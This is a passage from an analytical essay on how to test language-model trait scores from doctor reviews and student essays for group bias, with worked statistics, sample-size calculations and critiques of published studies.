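Men now lead by 0.07 because 25 men with a cool manner have dropped out. Comparing the model with human readers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the readers would have no evidence about those men either. The Healthgrades reviews partly fit this pattern. In primary care, the odds that a review mentioned the doctor's manner were 1.13 times as high for women as for men, and criticism accounted for much of the difference.

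Luo and colleagues dropped missing scores because they took the result of Little's test as confirmation that the scores were missing completely at random, meaning that whether a doctor has a score is unrelated to what the doctor is like. Little's test can provide evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. It also can't detect whether a score is missing because of what its value would have been.

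Luo and colleagues' own results give reason for doubt. For openness, extraversion, emotional stability and sensitivity to clinical outcomes, the reviews contained less evidence about doctors with middling scores than about those with high or low ones, so doctors in the middle are probably more likely to have no score. Luo and colleagues also compared their results under several methods of filling in missing scores, but such methods usually assume that doctors without a score would score like similar doctors who have one.

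There is little sign that women went unscored more often than men. Women made up about 33% of the scored doctors, both for the trait with the fewest scores and for the traits with the most. The men and women without scores could have differed in other ways, though, so the missing scores may still have distorted the results.

Requiring written reviews can also exclude doctors before the model processes any text. Madanay and colleagues found that doctors with written reviews had lower average star ratings than doctors without any, so the requirement seems to exclude many doctors whose patients are content. The effect on a comparison of male and female doctors depends on whether it excludes as many men as women.

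### Scores based on few reviews

Even if two groups have the same average score, the group with fewer reviews per person will have more extreme scores. Suppose patients' opinions of every doctor average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between reviews, and a hospital flags doctors who score below 0.50. If the model's score is close to the average of the reviews, chance alone will put about 13% of doctors with five reviews below the cutoff, compared with about 1% of doctors with twenty. The same shares will score above 0.90. If female surgeons have fewer reviews than equally good male surgeons, the hospital will flag a larger share of the women, and a larger share of them will also score above 0.90.

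## Comparing the model's errors across groups

Researchers can use subgroup validation, which compares the model's scores with reference scores separately in each group of targets, to find errors that a name swap misses, such as misreading reviews written in a second language. Most published examples come from essays, interviews and chat transcripts, where the model scores the writer, but the statistics are the same for reviews.

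### Four statistics

The researchers first draw a random sample of targets from each group. Trained readers grade each target's reviews without seeing the model's scores, and the model then grades the same text with its usual prompt and settings. The researchers have to exclude any target who gets "No Evidence" from either the readers or the model, so they should also report how many targets they exclude from each group.

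Let S<sub>i</sub> be the model's score for target i and R<sub>i</sub> the reference score. For each group g, with n<sub>g</sub> members, the researchers calculate:

average error: E<sub>g</sub> = Σ(S<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>) / n<sub>g</sub>

spread of error: D<sub>g</sub> = √[ Σ(S<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub> − E<sub>g</sub>)² / (n<sub>g</sub> − 1) ]

correlation: r<sub>g</sub> = Σ(S<sub>i</sub> − S̄<sub>g</sub>)(R<sub>i</sub> − R̄<sub>g</sub>) / √[ Σ(S<sub>i</sub> − S̄<sub>g</sub>)² × Σ(R<sub>i</sub> − R̄<sub>g</sub>)² ]

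average score at reference level r: A<sub>g</sub>(r) = the mean of S<sub>i</sub> over group members with R<sub>i</sub> = r

The bars mark group averages. The extraction bias is the difference between two groups' average errors. The spread is the standard deviation of the errors. If it is large, many individuals get a wrong score even if the errors average out to zero. Human raters also disagree with each other, so *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* compares the spread of the model's errors with the spread of human raters' scores around their own average.

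Researchers often report only the correlation, which can miss a bias completely. Here are four men and four women, all invented, with the same four reference scores:

| Reference score | Model score for the man | Model score for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The correlation is 0.80 and the spread of error is 0.20 for both the men and the women. Yet every woman scores one full grade below the man whose reviews the readers judged equally good. The average error is zero for men and −0.25 for women. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because subtracting the same amount from every woman's score leaves it unchanged.

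Correlations can also differ between groups when the model treats both alike. If nearly everyone in a group has a similar reference score, even small errors can change how the model ranks its members and lower the correlation.

### Essay scores by race

The best-known comparison by race comes from the testing organization ETS. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of expert raters on 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12, using a scale from 1 to 6. "Zero-shot" means that the model saw the scoring guide but no graded examples. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published figures from a June 2024 draft.

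GPT-4o gave lower scores on average than the experts did for every group, with an overall average of 2.8 compared with the experts' 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the experts. Neither GPT-4o nor the experts had information about the students' race.

Asian American students also had the highest scores from the human raters, which suggests an explanation that has nothing to do with race. The experts gave 732 essays a perfect 6, and GPT-4o gave three. A model that is reluctant to use the top of the scale takes the most points from the best writers, whoever they are. Suppose that GPT-4o shrank every essay's distance from the lowest mark by a third:

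model score = 1 + (2/3) × (human score − 1)

An average of 3.7 would become 2.8, and an average of 4.3 would become 3.2. These published figures come from a rule that ignores race.

But the same rule would take fewer points from groups with lower human averages, and this doesn't seem to have happened. One reader of the article calculated from its table that the model's scores for Black and Hispanic students were 73% of their human scores, compared with 75% for Asian American students and 77% for white students. If the rule is roughly right, Black and Hispanic students lost more points than it predicts, and the model may be penalizing them rather than the group named in the headline. Comparing each group's average model score at each human score would test this.

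The direction of such errors also depends on the system, so a result for one model is a poor guide to the next. According to The Hechinger Report, an older ETS program called e-rater tended to score test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. A later system based on the BERT language model also scored Asian Americans higher than humans did.

Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, found smaller differences in a wider range of models. They compared errors on essays by Asian and non-Asian English learners, and by learners aged up to 25 and over 25. They first gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, three essays with human scores. The models' errors were similar across groups for most types of essay, but differed by up to 5% for commentaries and suggestions. At most 377 of the 2,466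 essays were suggestions, so chance could easily have produced some of the difference for that type.

The graded examples may partly explain the contrast with Johnson and Zhang. The examples cut GPT-4o's average absolute error from 0.36 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale. But Oketch and colleagues report the group comparison only for scoring with examples, so it isn't clear whether the examples also reduced any bias. English learners from Asia are also a very different group from Asian American schoolchildren.

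### Personality scores from people's own words

Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality from Facebook posts and compared the results for men and women. The correlations between the inferred scores and users' own questionnaire answers didn't differ significantly between the sexes, but the average inferred scores did. Judging by the reported test statistics, women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men rated themselves, while GPT-4 scored them about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable. It also scored women about half a standard deviation more extraverted, although the self-reports showed no significant difference. Women rated themselves clearly higher on neuroticism, but GPT-4's scores showed no significant gap.

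Compared with self-reports, the same model thus widened one gap between men and women, created another and removed a third. The correlations didn't show these differences. Self-reports describe the writers rather than their text, so part of each discrepancy could come from what men and women chose to post.

Peters and Matz also report that the size of the error, ignoring its direction, was larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. This could mean that men's scores were too low on average, or that they were right on average but more scattered. Measuring the average signed error and the spread of the errors separately distinguishes the two.

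Their next study gives the average errors with their signs. For Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, 566 people each sent 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4. GPT-4 then rated their personalities from the transcripts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the self-reported scores. Two results show why it takes more than one statistic to compare groups:

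| Trait and groups | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, younger users | 0.195 | −0.87 |
| Conscientiousness, older users | 0.181 | −1.18 |
| Agreeableness, income under $50,000 | 0.321 | −0.85 |
| Agreeableness, income over $50,000 | 0.135 | −0.79 |

GPT-4 underrated older users' conscientiousness by 0.31 points more than younger users', although its scores correlated with self-reports about equally well in both groups. For agreeableness, the average errors were similar across income groups, but the scores correlated much less strongly with self-reports among people with higher incomes.

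Peters and colleagues conclude that accuracy varied little between groups. They compared the model's average error on five traits by gender, age, race, education and income, and seven of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. If there were no real differences, only one or two would be expected by chance. The seven significant results are stronger evidence of bias than their summary implies, particularly for age, where three of the five traits differed. The evidence from correlations is weaker, since only two of the 25 comparisons of correlations were significant.

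In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues used human observers as well as self-reports. Four trained raters watched each of 685 mock job interviews, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the transcripts. The researchers fitted one regression to all the ratings and tested whether group gaps, such as the gap between men and women, depended on the source of the rating. If the gap is 0.10 in the observers' ratings and 0.15 in GPT-4's, the regression estimate for GPT-4 is the extra 0.05, which is the same quantity as the extraction bias. They found that the models reproduced the observers' biases and sometimes increased them.

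### Matching on the reference score

Researchers can separate a penalty for a group from a general tendency to give few high scores by comparing people with the same reference score. Gayed (2026) did this in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, using essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Gayed fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 scored essays and used it to grade 12,100 others, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained ETS raters had scored these essays from 1 to 5, but the public data include only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

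Overall accuracy barely differed by language. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays in the right band and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays. Within the bands, the two groups were far apart:

| Band from human raters | German speakers' essays in the right band | Japanese speakers' essays in the right band |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| High | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The model tended to score German speakers' essays higher than Japanese speakers' essays in the same band. As a result, it was more accurate for German speakers on good essays and for Japanese speakers on middling ones. These differences largely canceled out in overall accuracy.

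The pattern also held across regions, with speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scoring higher on average in every band than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

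These gaps could appear even if the model were unbiased, because the reference scores contain random error. A reader may be having a harsh day or may miss a sentence. Suppose a surgeon and a family doctor both have a reference score of 0.50 for manner, where surgeons average 0.74 and family doctors 0.63. The surgeon's score is further below the group's average, so the reader is more likely to have been too harsh. On average, surgeons with a reference score of 0.50 will therefore have slightly better reviews than family doctors with the same score. A model that read every review perfectly would score those surgeons higher and would appear to favor them.

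The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the reference scores, written ρ, which is the share of their variation that doesn't come from random error. If ρ is the same in both groups and the scores roughly follow bell curves, a perfect model will show an apparent offset of

(1 − ρ) × (difference between the groups' average reference scores).

Zhang and colleagues' raters reached a reliability of 0.91 for extraversion and 0.77 for conscientiousness. At a reliability of 0.80, the offset would be 0.20 × 0.11 = 0.022 between surgeons and family doctors, but only 0.004 between men and women whose averages differ by 0.02. The objection therefore matters much less for gender than for specialty, unless the text gap is large.

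Group averages differ widely in the TOEFL data. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, and 17% of Japanese speakers' essays. The broad bands add to the problem, because a group with many high scores will probably also have more essays near the top of each band. If the objection is right, the languages with the most high-band essays should also get the highest model scores within each band. They do, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 across the 11 languages.

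Gayed acknowledges that the bands are too coarse to rule out real differences in quality within them. A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. If human scores in each region followed a bell curve, the shares of essays in the three bands would imply averages of about 3.6 for the European languages and 3.1 for the East Asian ones. A perfect model would then show the following gaps within bands:

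| Band | Gap Gayed found | Perfect model, ρ = 1 | Perfect model, ρ = 0.8 | Perfect model, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

If the human scores are fairly reliable (ρ = 0.8), the objection would explain at least half of the gap in each band. At a lower reliability (ρ = 0.6), it would explain nearly all of the gap in every band except the medium one, where part of the gap would remain. The TOEFL study therefore doesn't rule out the objection, and its offsets are probably much larger than any real bias.

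An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed describes, gives some evidence of a real offset. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection. The model was more lenient than the human raters with all four language groups in the test, and most lenient with German speakers, by 0.29 standard deviations. This comparison subtracts the human scores without matching on them, so random errors by the raters cancel out. A reluctance to give high scores wouldn't explain the leniency toward German speakers, because they had the most high scores and would have been hurt by it. Still, the model's leniency may partly reflect its training on essays from the same collection.

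When group averages differ, simple subtraction can make a general compression of the scale look like bias against the higher-scoring group, and matching can make random error in the reference scores look like bias in that group's favor. If both methods show the same group at a disadvantage, bias is a much more likely explanation. Having two people grade each target independently also helps, since their agreement gives an estimate of ρ, which researchers can use to subtract the offset that a perfect model would show. The table in Johnson and Zhang's draft has a column that adjusts for randomness in the human ratings.

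### How many profiles a comparison needs

Luo and colleagues had human assessors grade 300 physician profiles and compared those grades with the output of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the full set of physicians. They did not break the comparison down by gender, but they reported the size of Flash's errors, which is enough to work out what a comparison of men and women could have detected.

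Flash's root-mean-square error against the assessors was 0.2625. This is the square root of the average squared error. It combines the average error with the spread, so the spread can't be much larger than 0.26. About a third of the scored physicians were women, so a random 300 would include roughly 100 women and 200 men. The 95% margin of error on the extraction bias is then

1.96 × 0.2625 × √(1/100 + 1/200) ≈ 0.063.

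The study's largest gender gap was in perceived clinical competence, with a Cohen's d of 0.177. Luo and colleagues don't give the standard deviation for that trait in the text, but if it is 0.35, as for social trust signals, the gap is about 0.062 points. If the comparison had found an extraction bias of 0.03, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09, which includes both no bias and enough bias to account for the entire gap.

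Detecting a smaller bias takes far more profiles. For an 80% chance of detecting a true extraction bias of 0.02, about a third of the competence gap, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2625 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,700 profiles.

That makes 5,400 profiles in total, 18 times as many as the assessors graded. A random sample with one woman for every two men would need about 6,100, so sampling equal numbers of each is more efficient. Detecting a bias half as large would take four times as many profiles.

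A model that agrees more closely with human readers needs fewer profiles per group. Of the six models, GPT-4.1 had the smallest root-mean-square error against the assessors, at 0.2174, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,850 profiles per group. Flash ranked fourth on average absolute error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Luo and colleagues used as a judge, had the largest.

Using the judge's grades as reference scores would save money, since Pro graded 1,200 profiles, but it would measure how far one Google model departs from another. If both underrated women by the same amount, the extraction bias would appear to be zero. This problem would remain even though the margin of error would shrink to about 0.023, based on 400 women, 800 men and Flash's root-mean-square error of 0.1885 against Pro.

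These calculations assume the ten traits have the same spread, because the published error figures combine them. A trait that Flash graded less consistently would need more profiles. Testing ten traits also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and the model had no bias, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The traits are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but researchers should still choose their main comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

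### Small and overlapping groups

A group that makes up 5% of physicians would have about 15 members among 300 profiles. With so few members, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.93, so the data couldn't show whether the model's scores match the readers' closely or only loosely in this group. The interval for the average error would extend about 0.15 points either way, more than half a grade.

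In Gayed's study, only 15 German speakers wrote essays in the low band, and the model put three of them in the right band. That is an accuracy of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 45%. Zhang and colleagues had only seven non-binary participants, too few for a useful estimate of that group.

Small groups are hard to avoid because biases can affect combinations of characteristics. Researchers call groups such as Black women or older immigrant men intersectional. Comparing men with women, and then Black doctors with white doctors, can miss a bias against one combination. Suppose a sample has equal numbers in four groups, with these average errors:

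| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black doctors | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| White doctors | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| All doctors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the extraction bias is zero by gender and zero by race, but the model underrates Black women by 0.04 and overrates white women by the same amount. Real errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation could still make a bias look much smaller than it is for the people it affects most.

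To have the same 80% chance of detecting a gap between men and women that is 0.02 larger among Black doctors than among white doctors, researchers would need about 21,600 profiles in four equal groups, four times as many as for an overall difference of 0.02 between men and women. A random sample would have to be much larger, because Black women are a small share of US physicians. Deliberately including more members of small groups helps, as long as researchers don't treat the sample as representative when they calculate averages for all doctors.

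When groups are small, most comparisons will be non-significant whether or not the model is fair. In the chatbot study, the correlation for openness was 0.315 among people without a college education and 0.161 among graduates. The difference was non-significant, with a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold. But the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of about 0.3, so they don't show that GPT-4 inferred openness equally well in both groups.

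To support a claim of equality, researchers need the equivalence test described earlier for name swaps. With a margin of 0.02 and Flash's error spread, they would need about 3,700 profiles per group to have a 90% chance of passing if there were no true bias. With the 300 profiles that the assessors graded, the 90% interval would be about 0.11 wide, too wide to fit between −0.02 and 0.02 even if the estimated bias were zero.

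## What validation across groups does and does not establish

Suppose researchers grade enough profiles and find that a model's average error is the same for men and women. To conclude that the trait scores are fair, they need five premises:

1. The model agrees with human readers.
2. It agrees with them equally well in every group.
3. The human readers are a fair standard.
4. The doctors in the validation sample resemble the doctors whom the model will score.
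5. The score measures what its user needs.

Luo and colleagues write that their validation "demonstrates reliability across demographic groups". That claim depends on the first two premises, but some of the uses they suggest, such as measuring the quality of care, depend on all five.

### Agreement overall and in each group

The evidence of overall agreement is good. Human and model grades correlated at 0.72 to 0.89, depending on the trait. The assessors graded each profile before and after they saw the models' answers, so the correlations are independent evidence only if they use the first grades.

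A single agreement figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of one step on a scale, such as Moderate instead of Moderate to High, from errors of two or more steps, which suggest that the model has misunderstood the text or the trait. It also estimates how many one-step errors come from ambiguous text. Two new people grade the same material, and the researchers record how often these people (h) and the model (m) miss the agreed grade by one step. They then attribute a share h/(h + m) of the model's one-step errors to the text. If people miss 20% of the time and the model 30%, that share is 40%. The estimate is rough, because even if the model erred exactly as often as people, the formula would attribute half of its one-step errors to the model. Comparing the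 model's error rate with people's is still useful for assessing fairness, because if readers disagree more about women's reviews than about men's, lower agreement between model and readers for women may not be due to a flaw in the model.

There is much less evidence on separate groups. The October 2025 paper and its supplement report agreement for all physicians together and differences between men's and women's scores, but they don't report agreement by gender, race or age. Luo and colleagues describe physician data that include gender, specialty and location but not race or age, so they would have needed another source to compare agreement by race or age. They may have compared agreement for men and women without publishing the result, or they may have meant only that the sample was diverse.

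A pooled correlation can stay high when the model does badly on a small group, so validation on a diverse sample isn't enough to show that the model works for every group. Suppose the correlation is 0.85 for 95% of doctors and 0.40 for the other 5%, and both groups have the same average and spread. The pooled correlation is then about 0.83, well inside the published range. Even if the small group's scores were pure noise, it would be about 0.81.

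The published paper contains no direct support for its claim of reliability across groups. The researchers could use their existing data to test part of the claim by comparing Flash's errors for the men and women among the 300 profiles. That sample is too small to detect the biases that seem most likely, but the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.09, which is more than a third of a grade.

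### When readers share the reviewers' stereotypes

Reference scores are only as fair as the people who give them. Suppose a fair reader would give some set of women's reviews a certain average score. The human readers score them lower by b<sub>R</sub> and the model scores them lower by b<sub>M</sub>, while both score men's reviews fairly. The comparison then gives

measured extraction bias = b<sub>M</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>.

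If the readers and the model mark women down by the same amount, the model passes. If the readers mark women down by 0.03 and the model doesn't, the measured bias is −0.03, and the fair model appears to favor women. Training the model to match the readers would then teach it their prejudice. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that once a model agrees with people about as well as the ambiguity of the task allows, pushing agreement further can fit it to noise and personal biases in the human labels.

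Luo and colleagues don't mention hiding the doctors' gender from the assessors. Most reviews reveal it within a sentence or two.

Casabianca and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from a diverse population and checking whether they agree equally well about each group of test takers. Both steps are sensible, but agreement among raters can't expose a stereotype they all share. Researchers could test for one by preparing a second version of each profile, with the name removed and "the doctor" in place of every pronoun, and randomly assigning which version each reader gets. If women score lower in the original version than in the neutral one, and men don't, the readers are responding to gender. The researchers could then use the neutral grades as reference scores while the model continues to grade the original text. Some stereotypes would remain, since the neutral version may still describe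 one surgeon as "lovely" and another as "brilliant".

### Whose reading does the model match?

Readers may also interpret the same words differently because of their backgrounds. If a model's judgments resemble those of some groups more than others, its measured accuracy will depend on who is on the panel of raters.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found little cause for concern. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and compared the labels with those of people of known gender, race and education. The models did not consistently agree more with any one group across the four datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group or another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models'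 agreement with them far better than demographics did.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini's *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) is less reassuring. They tested 23 open-weight models and found that, without any demographic instructions, the models' ratings came closest to those of white and college-educated raters. They compared the full spread of a model's ratings with the spread within each group of people, because averages can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, men and women give a Reddit comment the same average rating for offensiveness, but the men cluster near the middle of the scale while some of the women choose the extremes. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions matched white raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.047, which is like shifting about a fifth of a model's probability by one step on a five-point scale. The gaps between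 male and female raters averaged less than 0.01.

These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and Brown and colleagues also found that the models tended to agree more with white raters in that collection. The opposite result came from a toxicity dataset whose raters had volunteered through a website. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white raters into one group, which could hide differences between groups such as Black and Asian raters.

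Age may matter too. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups find Reddit comments. With a few graded examples in the prompt, its estimates were off by 24.5 percentage points for people aged 50 and over and by 8.0 points for people under 35. Only about a tenth of the ratings came from the older group, so its true average is uncertain. Occhipinti and colleagues similarly found that most instruction-trained models came closest to the youngest raters, but the two findings aren't fully independent because both studies used ratings from the same collection.

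*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent pattern of demographic misalignment across four small models and four content-moderation datasets. However, the paper profiles each model using only cases in which it chose a label that no human rater had chosen, so the result describes only the models' most unusual answers.

Models probably agree with some readers more than others, depending on race, education and perhaps age, but not noticeably on gender. All these studies used short texts such as tweets and emails, so the size of the differences for reviews of doctors is unknown. Still, the psychologically trained assessors in the physician study have probably all been to college, and models tend to agree well with readers who have. Models could agree less with the patients who write and read the reviews.

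Telling a model to read as a woman or a Black patient may not replace recruiting a varied panel. Occhipinti and colleagues tested such instructions on ratings of offensiveness. The instruction-trained models raised their ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 when told to rate as a woman, although women's real ratings were within 0.003 of the average. The models also matched Black raters less well when told to answer as Black raters than they had without the instruction.

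### A judge from the same family

A judge model that shares the scorer's errors will miss them, as will human readers with the same prejudice. In the physician study, Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of six extraction models and also used it as the judge. Pro had the smallest errors of the six when measured against the judge but the largest average error when measured against the human assessors, so the first result mostly reflects the model's agreement with itself.

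Flash, a model from the same family as Pro, also had smaller errors when measured against Pro's scores than against human grades. Part of that difference may be due to greater random error in the human grades, which would make any model look less accurate.

Studies of models that judge other models' answers have often found that judges favor answers from their own model family. The clearest example is *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it isn't clear how much judges favored the other model in their family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families and that Llama and Mistral judges did not.

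A judge may also prefer its family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that addresses this with tasks that have checkable answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrects for quality by subtracting the scores that human raters and unrelated judges gave. It finds no clear favoritism in any of three families, with estimates between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations.

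Favoritism therefore seems to vary with the models and the task. For trait scores, it matters more whether two models make the same mistakes about the same groups, which these studies of favoritism don't measure. A judge from another company would be an improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee different mistakes. Ten of the 12 later models in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues favored women, so models from different families can easily share a bias.

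### Star ratings from the same patients

The correlations between trait scores and star ratings, from 0.41 to 0.81, are circular in another way. If patients are prejudiced against female doctors, their prejudice may affect both the stars and the text. A model that reproduced the prejudice would then match the stars better than a model that removed it.

Reproducing patients' prejudice can slightly raise a model's correlation with their star ratings. Suppose male and female doctors provide equally good care, a third of the doctors are women, and patients rate women 0.2 standard deviations lower for the same care. Suppose also that chance adds half as much variance to the ratings as quality does. A model that measured quality perfectly but reproduced the prejudice would have a correlation of 0.818 with the ratings, compared with 0.814 for the same model without the prejudice. Someone who picked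 the model with the higher correlation would pick the wrong one. More importantly, star ratings are nearly useless for detecting a bias of this size in either direction.

The star ratings may even reflect prejudice that the text doesn't. Madanay and colleagues found that female primary care doctors were less likely than male ones to get high ratings when patients made the same kind of complaint. Scoring those complaints accurately would therefore slightly lower a model's agreement with the stars.

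### Ten traits or one general impression?

The model's scores for interpersonal qualities and sensitivity to patient satisfaction have a correlation of 0.928, so each accounts for 86% of the variance in the other, even though the prompt defines them as different things. This is the strongest sign that the model mostly measures how much patients liked the doctor.

If two model scores measure different traits, each should normally agree better with a human grade for the same trait than with the other score. Here the two model scores correlate at 0.928, while the best agreement between human and model grades on any trait is 0.89. This suggests that the two scores may not measure different traits, but the comparison isn't conclusive because random error in the human grades lowers the second figure.

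There are several possible explanations. Doctors who communicate well may usually care about their patients' comfort. Patients who like a doctor may praise everything or write too little for anyone to tell the two traits apart. One grade may also influence another, since the model produces all five patient judgments in a single answer.

Human grades could help separate these explanations. If the assessors' grades for the two traits also correlate at about 0.93 on the same profiles, the overlap probably comes from the reviews, or from a general impression that people form too. If their grades correlate at only 0.70, the model is failing to distinguish traits that people can tell apart. Having the model grade each trait in a separate request would show whether grading both in one answer contributes to the overlap. These checks test what psychologists call discriminant validity, which Casabianca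 and colleagues list as evidence for automated scores.

Luo and colleagues argue from a regression that the traits contribute independently to patient satisfaction. They state a limit of 5 for the variance inflation factor, which measures how much overlap between predictors increases the uncertainty of each estimated effect. But two predictors with a correlation of 0.928 have a factor of at least

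1 / (1 − 0.928²) ≈ 7.2.

Either the regression left out one of the two traits, the correlation was lower among the physicians in the regression, or the overlap exceeded the limit.

Some overlap between trait scores is harmless. The supplement uses the same three favorable reviews as examples of high agreeableness and of high interpersonal qualities, which is reasonable because both definitions mention empathy. Overlap becomes a fairness problem when complaints about one thing lower the score for another. Dunivin and colleagues found that negative reviews of female doctors mentioned staff, costs or waiting times more often than negative reviews of male doctors did. If a complaint about a long wait lowers a female doctor's agreeableness score, she loses points for something unrelated to that trait. A comparison with human readers would reveal this problem only if the readers themselves kept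 the traits separate.

### From the sample to the doctors a hospital scores

Luo and colleagues drew their validation sample at random, so it should resemble the 226,999 physicians in the study reasonably well. The validation is weaker evidence for other uses. A hospital might want to score newly qualified doctors with two reviews each, reviews written after August 2021, or reviews from its own website, or it might have to switch to a newer model. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that testing organizations keep comparing machine scores with human ratings after a system goes into use, and check whether a language model's scores stay consistent over time.

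A sample can also be representative of the country but not of a particular hospital. Suppose the extraction bias is 0.03 against women among surgeons and 0.02 in women's favor among other doctors, and surgeons make up 40% of both the men and the women. The national average is

0.4 × 0.03 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.

The model passes validation, but its scores have the full bias of 0.03 at a hospital that employs only surgeons. A hospital can reduce this risk by grading a sample of its own doctors' reviews or by asking for results within each specialty.

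### From reviews to what the user needs

Even perfect agreement with fair readers would show only that the model reads the reviews correctly. The readers and the model see the same text, so comparing them can't show whether the reviews describe the doctor accurately.

Recent studies suggest modest expectations for what reviews can measure. *Online reviews in primary care*, which covers 9,307 Google reviews of German general practices, found that favorable reviews often used words such as "friendly" and "competent", while negative ones often called someone unfriendly or impolite. It concludes that reviews are at best a partial signal of care, focused on patients' experience. *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework* sorted 2,381 reviews of hospitals in Wuxi, China, by topic. Efficiency and process came up most often, ahead of attitude and communication,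 and a doctor controls only some of these. The Wuxi study notes that reviews depend on who chooses to post, and recommends using them alongside formal patient surveys, complaint records and quality indicators.

Researchers who want to know how doctors come across in public reviews can accept these limits, because the reviews are what they are studying, but a hospital that wants to reward good care needs outside evidence. It could survey a random sample of each doctor's patients and check whether male and female doctors with the same trait score get the same average survey result. If the women do better in the survey than men with equal trait scores, the trait scores understate how well patients in general regard the women. Surveyed patients can be prejudiced too, so to measure how doctors behave, the hospital would need sources such as trained observers or records of follow-up calls.

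### What a large comparison can rule out

Subgroup validation can still limit how much of a gap extraction bias explains. Suppose researchers grade about 5,300 men and 5,300 women and find an extraction bias of zero for perceived competence, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.01. If men lead by 0.062 in the model's scores, they must lead by between 0.052 and 0.072 in the readers' scores. Extraction bias can then account for at most about a sixth of the lead in the model's scores. The rest must come from the doctors' work, the patients, the choice to post, or a prejudice that affects both the readers' scores and the model's.

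This result would hold regardless of how the model produces its scores. A response to women's names, trouble with second-language reviews and unbalanced examples in the prompt would all contribute to the average error, so the researchers wouldn't have to anticipate each one. Swapping names tests only for the first. Opposite errors could still cancel out in the average, but separate results by specialty and by reference score would make such cancellation much less likely.

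If the readers had worked from neutral versions of the reviews, the result would also rule out most prejudice triggered directly by names and pronouns. That is nearly all the assurance a study of how patients describe male and female doctors could reasonably need, but a decision about a doctor's pay would require much more.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
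| Agreement with human readers, all doctors together | The grades follow what people find in the reviews | Errors in particular groups |
| Average error by group, with a narrow interval | The model adds little to the gap that readers find | Prejudices that readers and model share; doctors unlike the sample |
| Readers grade versions with and without gender cues | Names and pronouns don't sway the readers | Stereotypes in the reviewers' choice of words |
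| Counterfactual swap on the model | Names and pronouns don't sway the model | Misread wording; gaps already in the reviews |
| Agreement with a judge model | Two models read the reviews alike | Errors they share, especially within a family |
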